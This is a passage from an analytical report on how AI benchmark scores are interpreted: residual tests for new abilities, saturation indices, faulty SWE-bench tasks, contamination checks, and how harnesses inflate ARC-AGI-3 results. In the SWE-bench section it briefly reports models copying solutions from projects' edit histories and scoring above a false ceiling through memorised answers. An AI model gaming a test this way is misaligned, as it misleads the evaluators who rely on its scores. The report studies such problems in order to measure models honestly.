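An unexpectedly high score may still be due to contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. Or the developer may have trained the model on very similar tasks, or given it a better harness than earlier models had. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence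 that the two companies were optimising for different things, which is a more modest and more plausible conclusion than a new ability.

If evaluators measure the prediction error on the same models they used to fit the formula, they will underestimate it, because a flexible enough formula can match any scores it was fitted to. If they include the new benchmark in the index they predict from, its score will pull the prediction towards itself. They should also choose the benchmark in advance, because release announcements often list about twenty. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one score in twenty will differ from its prediction by more than twice the standard error by chance.

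A recent case shows how hard the test can be to apply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for the new model and for Opus 5.5, including these:

| Benchmark | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use, partial credit) | 87.2% | 89.3% | 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 67.7% | 74.2% | 6.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | 21.3% | 41.3% | 20.0 |
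| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot) | 39.4% | 64.9% | 25.5 |

RoboDojo stands out, but the gains in points aren't comparable because a model at 87% has little room to rise. A fairer comparison uses the odds, the score divided by its distance from 100%, because the logarithm of the odds is α(*C* − *D*) in the formula of Ho and colleagues. The odds rose by about a fifth on OSWorld and nearly tripled on RoboDojo. But a benchmark with a steep slope (a large α) will show a bigger change for the same rise in *C*. Telling a steep slope from a real surprise would require RoboDojo scores from many earlier models, and Anthropic's comparison has only three.

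Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* repeats Anthropic's statement that the model controls robots better even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If so, training on those exact tasks doesn't explain the improvement, but training on similar ones could. RoboDojo is only a good candidate for a new capability until someone does the calculation.

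A small residual doesn't prove that nothing is new, either, because the residual test can only detect abilities that don't already raise scores on the old benchmarks. Suppose a model learns to check its own work. Its scores in mathematics, coding and science may all go up, and the old benchmarks will then correctly predict a higher score on the new one.

### Predicting from what a task demands

The methods so far treat a benchmark as a unit, even though its questions may be quite different. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates each question on how much it demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. It then uses the questions that a model gets right and wrong to build a profile of how high a demand the model can meet on each scale. It compares this profile with the demands of an unseen task to predict whether the model will succeed.

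The sum in French from the start of this report would get low difficulty ratings for both arithmetic and French. If the older model's profile is well above both ratings, ADeLe would predict success. If the model fails anyway, the scales may not cover something the task requires, such as the step from one skill to the other.

This helps with new benchmarks because researchers can rate the questions before any model has tried them. If older models can already meet every demand, high scores from a newer one don't indicate a new ability. If the questions need the same abilities at a higher level, success shows that the model has more of an ability it already had. Success where the profile predicts failure would be more interesting. But someone has to choose the scales, and an ability without a scale can't appear in the profile.

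### What is the common factor?

All these predictions rely on benchmark scores being correlated, but critics doubt that a general ability explains the correlations. If every child in a primary school took arithmetic and reading tests, the scores would correlate strongly, mostly because older children are better at both. The correlation would be weaker within a single class. Similarly, language models differ in size and release date, and larger, later models tend to do better on everything. Epoch AI says of its own data that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

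Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. He proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which a model's size predicts its capabilities and its capabilities predict its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. When he fitted this to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival approach based on scaling laws. But Zhu reports that adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data only from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the overlap remained.

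Frontier developers mostly don't publish the size of their models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This lowered the general factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of the drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop. Zhu also points out that the adjustment removes real progress, since later models are better partly because developers have learned how to build them better. For someone choosing between two current models, the lesson is to compare models from about the same time.

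Shared training is harder to rule out. Most developers train on similar text from the web and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether their factor indicates general intelligence or "achievement", which in psychology means what someone has learned. Epoch AI's post on Claudiness describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improve together only because customers want all of them and developers fund work on each.

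The post counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. An uncontaminated benchmark of a very unusual task would be a stronger check. If models that are good at everything else were also good at that task, a deep ability would be the better explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a given model.

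Evaluators can run the residual test without settling this, since it only requires that old scores predict new ones. But the answer affects how they should interpret a large gap. In a deep world, an isolated leap on a clean test would be surprising and worth examining the model's internals to explain. In a contingent world, such leaps should happen whenever a company spends heavily on one skill. The skill could still be a new capability if the model can use it reliably beyond the tasks it trained on, but there would be less reason to expect other abilities to improve too.

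## What does a saturated benchmark show?

The residual test works only while a benchmark leaves room for a surprisingly high score. If the best models already score 98%, even a remarkable new ability can add at most two points. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and developers usually move to a harder one. It helps to find out first why the scores stopped rising, because a model that has memorised the answers can get the same score as one that has mastered the skill.

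### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near its ceiling and too close to tell apart statistically. If the scores are too close to tell apart but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and scores may spread out again when developers find better training methods. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, because models that all beat people may still differ from one another.

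Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields, looked stagnant for one company's models. In September 2026, OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed scores of 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6% for three Claude models. With 2,500 questions, a gap of 1.4 points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. But the models still missed over a third of the questions, so the test had room for higher scores.

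### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues also put a number on how closely the leading models bunch together. They take the highest score, *s*₁, and the fifth highest, *s*₅, and compare the gap with the error to expect from a limited number of questions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Reduce the number of questions, *n*, to an effective number, *n*ᵅ. The default α is 0.5, which gives the square root of *n*.
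2. Estimate the standard error of the gap: SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*ᵅ).
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
4. Calculate the index: exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 if the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call anything below 0.3 low or very low and count a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above.

Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. The result depends heavily on the discount in step 1:

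| | Default (counts as 20 questions) | All 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 0.103 | 0.023 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 0.39 | 1.74 |
| Saturation index | 0.86 (high) | 0.05 (low) |

The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and without the discount the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. But with the discount, the result is no longer a realistic estimate of how much scores vary by chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores of the study's top five models spanned 11.4 points. The default discount treats the 2,500 questions as 50, which makes that gap only 1.23 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally require. With all 2,500 questions counted, the gap is almost nine standard errors.

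A low index doesn't prove that the models differ, either. The gap in the right-hand column above is 1.74 standard errors, which is also below the study's threshold of 1.96 for a statistical difference, yet the index falls in the "low" saturation range.

When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated their results with every question counted, only 11 of 60 benchmarks stayed in the same band. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks, but whether a particular benchmark is "saturated" can depend on a setting the researcher chose. Anyone who calls a benchmark saturated should also give the top scores and the number of questions.

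Evaluators who have the individual answers can do better by comparing two models question by question. In the example, the best model got 16 more questions right than the fifth-best. If it solved everything the fifth-best solved plus 16 more, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it solved 56 questions that the fifth-best missed, but missed 40 that the fifth-best solved, chance is still a plausible explanation.

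The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but they had to look at the scores themselves to see it.

### Which benchmarks last longer?

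The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which had appeared in at least five reports from major developers. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties. On the default settings, 29 of the 60 were saturated. Counting every question can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is probably a high estimate.

Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two). This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the properties together. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

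Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so it is hard to separate the effect of who wrote a benchmark from the effect of its age. Such results also go out of date quickly. The study names ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an expert-made test that had resisted saturation, but by September 2026 OpenAI's table listed five models scoring 97.5% or more on the first version of ARC-AGI.

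Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping the questions private delays saturation, and they reject the idea that it does. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to justify rejecting it. If privacy halved the rate of saturation, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### How fast a hard test can fall

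FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which take specialists several days. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a news report by the Chinese outlet 量子位, puts the best score at launch at about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of 41 private problems. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

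The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If the grader had rejected right answers to all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% may understate what it could do, and some of the later rise may come from the update. But the update can't account for most of the climb from 5% to 97.6%.

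However, Tier 4 isn't saturated according to Akhtar and colleagues' index. The five best scores in OpenAI's table run from 97.6% down to 73.2%, which gives an index of about 0.18. Both verdicts make sense because Tier 4 still shows which of two weaker models is better, but it can't show whether the next model is better than Astra, which is mostly what evaluators looking for new capabilities care about.

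### Faulty questions and false ceilings

Errors in a benchmark can also make scores level off well below 100%, so that models seem to have reached a limit. The best-documented case is SWE-benchVerified, which has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the model is given a description of a problem and has to change the code to fix it, and hidden tests check the result. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the models or the tasks were limiting the scores.

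OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description. For example, one task's tests checked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description.

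If nobody could pass those 82 tasks by following the description, the highest score achievable that way would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

Models can score above a false ceiling if they have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning included both the parameter and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks.

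OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. In the audit, AI agents supervised by humans found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers found 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post based on an independent check of the whole set, puts the figure at 15 to 24%, counting only tasks that models can't solve.

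The top score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than should be possible. The engineers judged 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. By the engineers' count, a model that passed all of those and every sound task would score only about 75%. Any points above that must come from guessing unstated requirements, remembering them or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

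### Four explanations for a near-perfect score

Suppose the questions are sound and every leading model scores 99% on a test of 200 sums in French. The models may have mastered arithmetic in French. Or the test may be too narrow, because it uses only numbers below 70 and French number words become irregular above that (97 is *quatre-vingt-dix-sept*, "four-twenty-seventeen"). The answers may have leaked into the training data. Developers may also have drilled their models on thousands of sums that begin *combien font* ("how much is"), so that the models fail when the same sum appears in a story about apples.

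If the answers leaked, scores should drop on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Leaks may explain part of the drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. Astra still did much better than Sol, and the lower scores left room to measure further progress.

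When only some of the answers could have leaked, evaluators can compare scores on those problems with scores on the rest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant. Astra's score is stronger evidence that leaked answers don't explain high scores, because it missed only one problem in total and so missed at most one of the held-back problems that remained after the June update.

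You can tell that a test is narrow when models that score alike on it differ widely on related tasks. Answering exam questions about science, for example, is only part of being able to do science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.0% and Claude Fable 5 at 92.6%. On Terminal-Bench Science, where models have to carry out scientific work at a computer's command line, Astra scored 64.6% and Fable 5 scored 21.4%.

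Training aimed at the test is harder to detect. New questions in the same format won't reveal it, because a model drilled on *combien font* questions can answer new ones too. Evaluators have to change the format and also look at earlier models. If each new model gains on the famous test but barely improves on other tests of the same skill, its developer has probably trained for the test. If older models already had the same gap between formats, the test is more likely to be narrow. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of this kind of optimisation help explain why older benchmarks are more saturated, but they can't show it from their data.

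Mastery is the remaining explanation when a model also does well on new questions and in other formats. Success on a harder test in the same field is further evidence of mastery. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the study's top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, but the researchers recorded contamination, so those scores are hard to trust. The contamination hardly matters for the latest models, because a model that can solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 shouldn't need memorized answers to solve competition problems.

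A model that has mastered a benchmark can still fail some of its questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails the writer's favourite question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It is something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too.

### What a harder test adds

The same article argues that the usual design for a reasoning benchmark no longer works. Such a benchmark had text-only questions, answers that were easy to mark, and tasks that experts could do within hours and better than any model. The article recommends giving up at least one of these features. For example, Epoch AI staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the instructions each part first appeared. The best models got about 40% right.

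Other options are longer tasks, work that needs expert judges, or problems that people haven't solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses unsolved problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it, and the other four models scored 0%.

A harder test lets evaluators measure progress again, but a rise in its scores need not mean that models have gained a new ability. The formula of Ho and colleagues, in which a score depends on the model's capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*, makes this easy to see. With a slope of 2, two models would score as follows:

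| | Old test (*D* = 1) | Harder test (*D* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (*C* = 3) | 98% | 2% |
| Newer model (*C* = 5) | almost 100% | 50% |

The newer model's gains of two points on the old test and 48 on the harder one measure the same improvement, because the formula includes only one ability and the newer model has more of it. Someone who looked only at the harder test would wrongly think that the newer model could do something the older one couldn't.

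A change of format adds another complication. To do the furniture task, a model has to recognise parts in a photograph as well as follow instructions. It may reason well and still fail because it can't tell the screws apart. If the next model scores 80%, the improvement could come entirely from better vision.

Evaluators therefore need to give the harder test to the older models too. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes this point about a mathematical result that came from an unreleased OpenAI model and that a mathematician then reproduced with the public ChatGPT. FrontierMath Tier 4 provides some evidence of this kind. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. It could already solve some research-level problems, though not reliably, so much of the later rise probably came from models solving such problems more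 reliably and solving harder ones.

That may not be true of every problem. The one that Astra was the first to solve could have needed a method that no earlier model had. To find out, someone would have to give the older models many more attempts at it, then read Astra's solution to see whether the method was different.

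## How can a test tell a new skill from recall?

Even if Astra's solution to that last problem used a different method, the method might have been in its training data. Any test score is open to the same doubt. Training data can help a model with a test in three ways. The data may include the exact question and its answer, such as *combien font vingt-sept plus trente-cinq ?* followed by *soixante-deux*, which is called verbatim contamination. They may include a near copy, which has the same content in other words, such as an English translation or a story in which Marie has 27 apples and buys 35 more. Or they may include other tasks from the same family, such as thousands of other French sums but not this one.

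Practice is the hardest of these to detect, because there is no copied text to find and new problems don't expose it. A pupil who passes an exam after a hundred exercises has learned something, so practice isn't cheating in the ordinary sense. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) say explicitly in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it is not malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models. Newer models beat older ones on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, even when both were trained with similar amounts of computing. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on those tasks, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Outsiders can run this check only on models they can train further, which excludes most commercial ones.

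### Changed questions and changed rules

The easiest way to check for recall is to change the names and numbers in a question. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. The models they tested generally did worse when only the numbers changed. Some of the drops were small and could be due to chance, since a model that scores 90% on the 100 original questions has a standard error of about three points. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which could lower a model's score even if it hadn't relied on recall.

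Adding an irrelevant detail caused larger drops, of up to 65%. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. This failure may show that models are easily distracted rather than that they had memorised the original question.

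For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The simple version can be solved by the original method. In the hard version, a small edit stops that method from working. For example, changing *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 to *x*² − 5*x* + 5 = 0 means that it can no longer be factorised using whole numbers. Two models, both now long out of date, scored lower on the hard versions. OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. In some wrong answers, the model used the original method anyway, so it was recalling a procedure rather than an answer. But the hard versions also need more mathematics, so part of the drop would have happened without any memorisation.

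Evaluators can also keep the question and change the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks. One was addition in base nine, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 35 makes 63 instead of 62. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base ten and much worse in base nine. To check that the models could follow the new rule, the researchers asked simpler questions, such as which number comes after 18 in base nine (20). Across the tasks, the models usually did better than chance under the altered rules but clearly worse than under the normal ones.

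This suggests that much of the models' skill was tied to the usual conditions. It doesn't show that they were only reciting, since most people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine. The altered rules can also become familiar once developers train models on them.

### New questions, private questions and searches

A question written after a model's training data were collected can't be in those data. In March 2023, the software engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the recent problems may have been harder. OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench used the same idea three years later.

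New test questions can closely resemble older ones. When models did well on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web and found very similar versions of several of its problems on question-and-answer sites. A new test also becomes less reliable for later models, because their training data may include it.

Private test sets stay useful longer than public ones. Researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new questions to match GSM8K in style and difficulty for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, but the leading ones showed little sign of memorisation. However, testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Even if the questions stay private, a developer that knows the format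 can write thousands of similar ones.

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test questions. They usually look for shared n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words, but this misses paraphrases. Yang and colleagues showed this in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) by training a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4, and n-gram checks didn't catch the contamination. With a better search, they found that 8 to 18% of HumanEval, a coding test, overlapped with widely used open training sets.

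*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that a search by meaning through the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, found equivalents for 78% of the Codeforces problems tested. When the researchers trained models on duplicates of some benchmark questions, scores rose on other questions from the same benchmark, so even a partial leak can improve results across the whole test. But finding a copy doesn't prove that a model relied on it, and developers of frontier models don't publish their training data.

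### Can skill be bought with data?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that no test of skill alone can show intelligence. Given unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge built in by programmers, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task. The purchase shows little about how the system would cope with something else. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, his formula is

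intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows about a task at the start, and experience is the information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution goes beyond what the training examples determine. If the test only repeats the practice material, the difficulty is zero and success doesn't count. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

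Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because Chollet defines each quantity by the length of the shortest program that would do a job, and no general procedure can find that length. His practical substitute was a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one was supposed to help little with the next.

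That held for about five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports a winning score of 55.5% in the 2024 competition, which limited entrants' computing. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules, and the winning score fell to 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner reached 91.25%, and that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small has almost no general knowledge, so it looks like a good example of skill gained through practice on one family of puzzles.

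*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests, describes signs that large models also overfit by using knowledge of the benchmark. The models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and a Gemini model correctly named the colours that the numbers stand for, although nobody had told it the code.

### An unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that an agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step. It gets no rules or goal. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each game in a preview version had eight to ten levels, and each level introduced new mechanics.

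One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover by trial what the actions do, how to get through the maze, and how to deal with anyone in the way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it when it could also run code. Astra began with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat, one for predicting the patrols, and one for comparing its predictions with what happened on screen.

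The score depends on how many actions a player needs, which is Chollet's "experience" in a form that evaluators can count. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the launch formula for each completed level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score. At launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players.

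Squaring can exaggerate progress. If a model went from needing four times as many actions as people on every level to needing the same number, its score would rise from 6% to 100% even though it solved no more levels than before. But ARC Prize observes that frontier models tend to be all-or-nothing. Once a model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, so most of the rise in scores probably comes from models working out more games.

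These are the main scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but does send to companies when it tests their models:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
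| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores in the last three rows are less certain than the rest because they come from Faisal, who writes for a small technology site. ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the higher scores for those models and doesn't name the harness, but these scores match those from the provider's harness wherever both are known.

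With OpenAI's harness, Astra also used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median player who completed the level. That baseline is easier to beat than the second-best of ten.

### Does the gap belong to the model or the harness?

Astra's scores under the two harnesses differ by 37 points. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, so the model loses any reasoning it didn't write down. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories to fit the model's context window.

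The headline scores also used different reasoning settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both are at maximum effort. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", which is 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. Memory between moves evidently mattered more than the reasoning setting.

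OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's overall score with these settings as 38.3%, which allows a rough comparison of two models under two conditions:

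| | Standard harness | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from Sol to Astra adds 55 points in the first column and 60 in the second. Retaining the reasoning adds about 31 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. OpenAI ran Sol's second test itself, possibly on different games, so the exact differences aren't reliable. But both the model and the harness seem to have contributed to the gain. Many news reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and so attributed the effect of the harness to the new model.

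Some harnesses give a model much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with Sol, which had scored 13% on those games in the standard harness. ARC Prize has not verified these results, and when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Still, if the results are roughly right, models released before Opus 5 already had most of the reasoning ability these games need, but didn't organise their work this way unprompted.

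In Chollet's terms, a harness like this adds priors, because its designers have supplied a strategy. That strategy may fit only the games they had in mind. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so almost all of its success came from the harness designers' work.

Chollet objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The Decoder quotes him as accepting general settings "available to all API users" if companies report the settings and the cost. This seems right, because retained reasoning helps with any long task and adds no knowledge of the games. Astra's 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what the model can do with its normal memory. The standard score is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same interface.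 But to show that Astra has a *new* capability, evaluators would have to run Sol and other earlier models on the same games with the same memory.

### Can a published format stay unfamiliar?

ARC Prize says that the games can't be memorised because some of them are hidden. Hiding games protects well against verbatim contamination and fairly well against near copies, but not against practice on similar games. Anyone can play the 25 public games, and a developer could build thousands in the same style and reward a model for exploring them efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, acknowledges that even careful sets of fixed puzzles can become vulnerable to overfitting as developers target them with training data. It presents interactive games as one way forward, but developers can also train models specifically for those.

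Some evidence suggests that this has happened. Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, and ARC Prize attributes its lead in July to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

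Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. The comparison provides some evidence, but not much, because it covers only one model and a single odd game could easily skew the result. Astra's score most needs explaining, but nobody has published a similar check on that model.

The action count can't distinguish a new skill from recall either, because it measures the experience a model gains inside a game but not the practice it had beforehand. In Chollet's formula, knowledge of similar games counts as a prior and should lower the result, but ARC-AGI-3 makes no deduction for it. Human players also bring years of gaming experience, but a model could have practised on far more games, and outsiders don't know how many.

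Even if Astra practised on a huge number of such games, with OpenAI's harness it can enter one it has never seen, work out the rules and finish nearly every level in fewer actions than the median player. Earlier models could sometimes do as well. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 played at or above human level in four games that no model had solved before, though it scored only 30.2% overall. Astra's skill is a capability because it is reliable over a class of tasks, but Opus 5 already had a less reliable form of it. Whether Astra practised on similar games matters for judging how wide that class is. ARC Prize accepts that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

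ARC Prize's other reply to the objection is to keep changing the test. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. The most informative scores will be first-day results from models that were finished before their developers knew the format. These models should be tested with both harnesses, because a low score with the standard one could again be partly a failure of memory.

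## Does further training create an ability or bring out one that was there?

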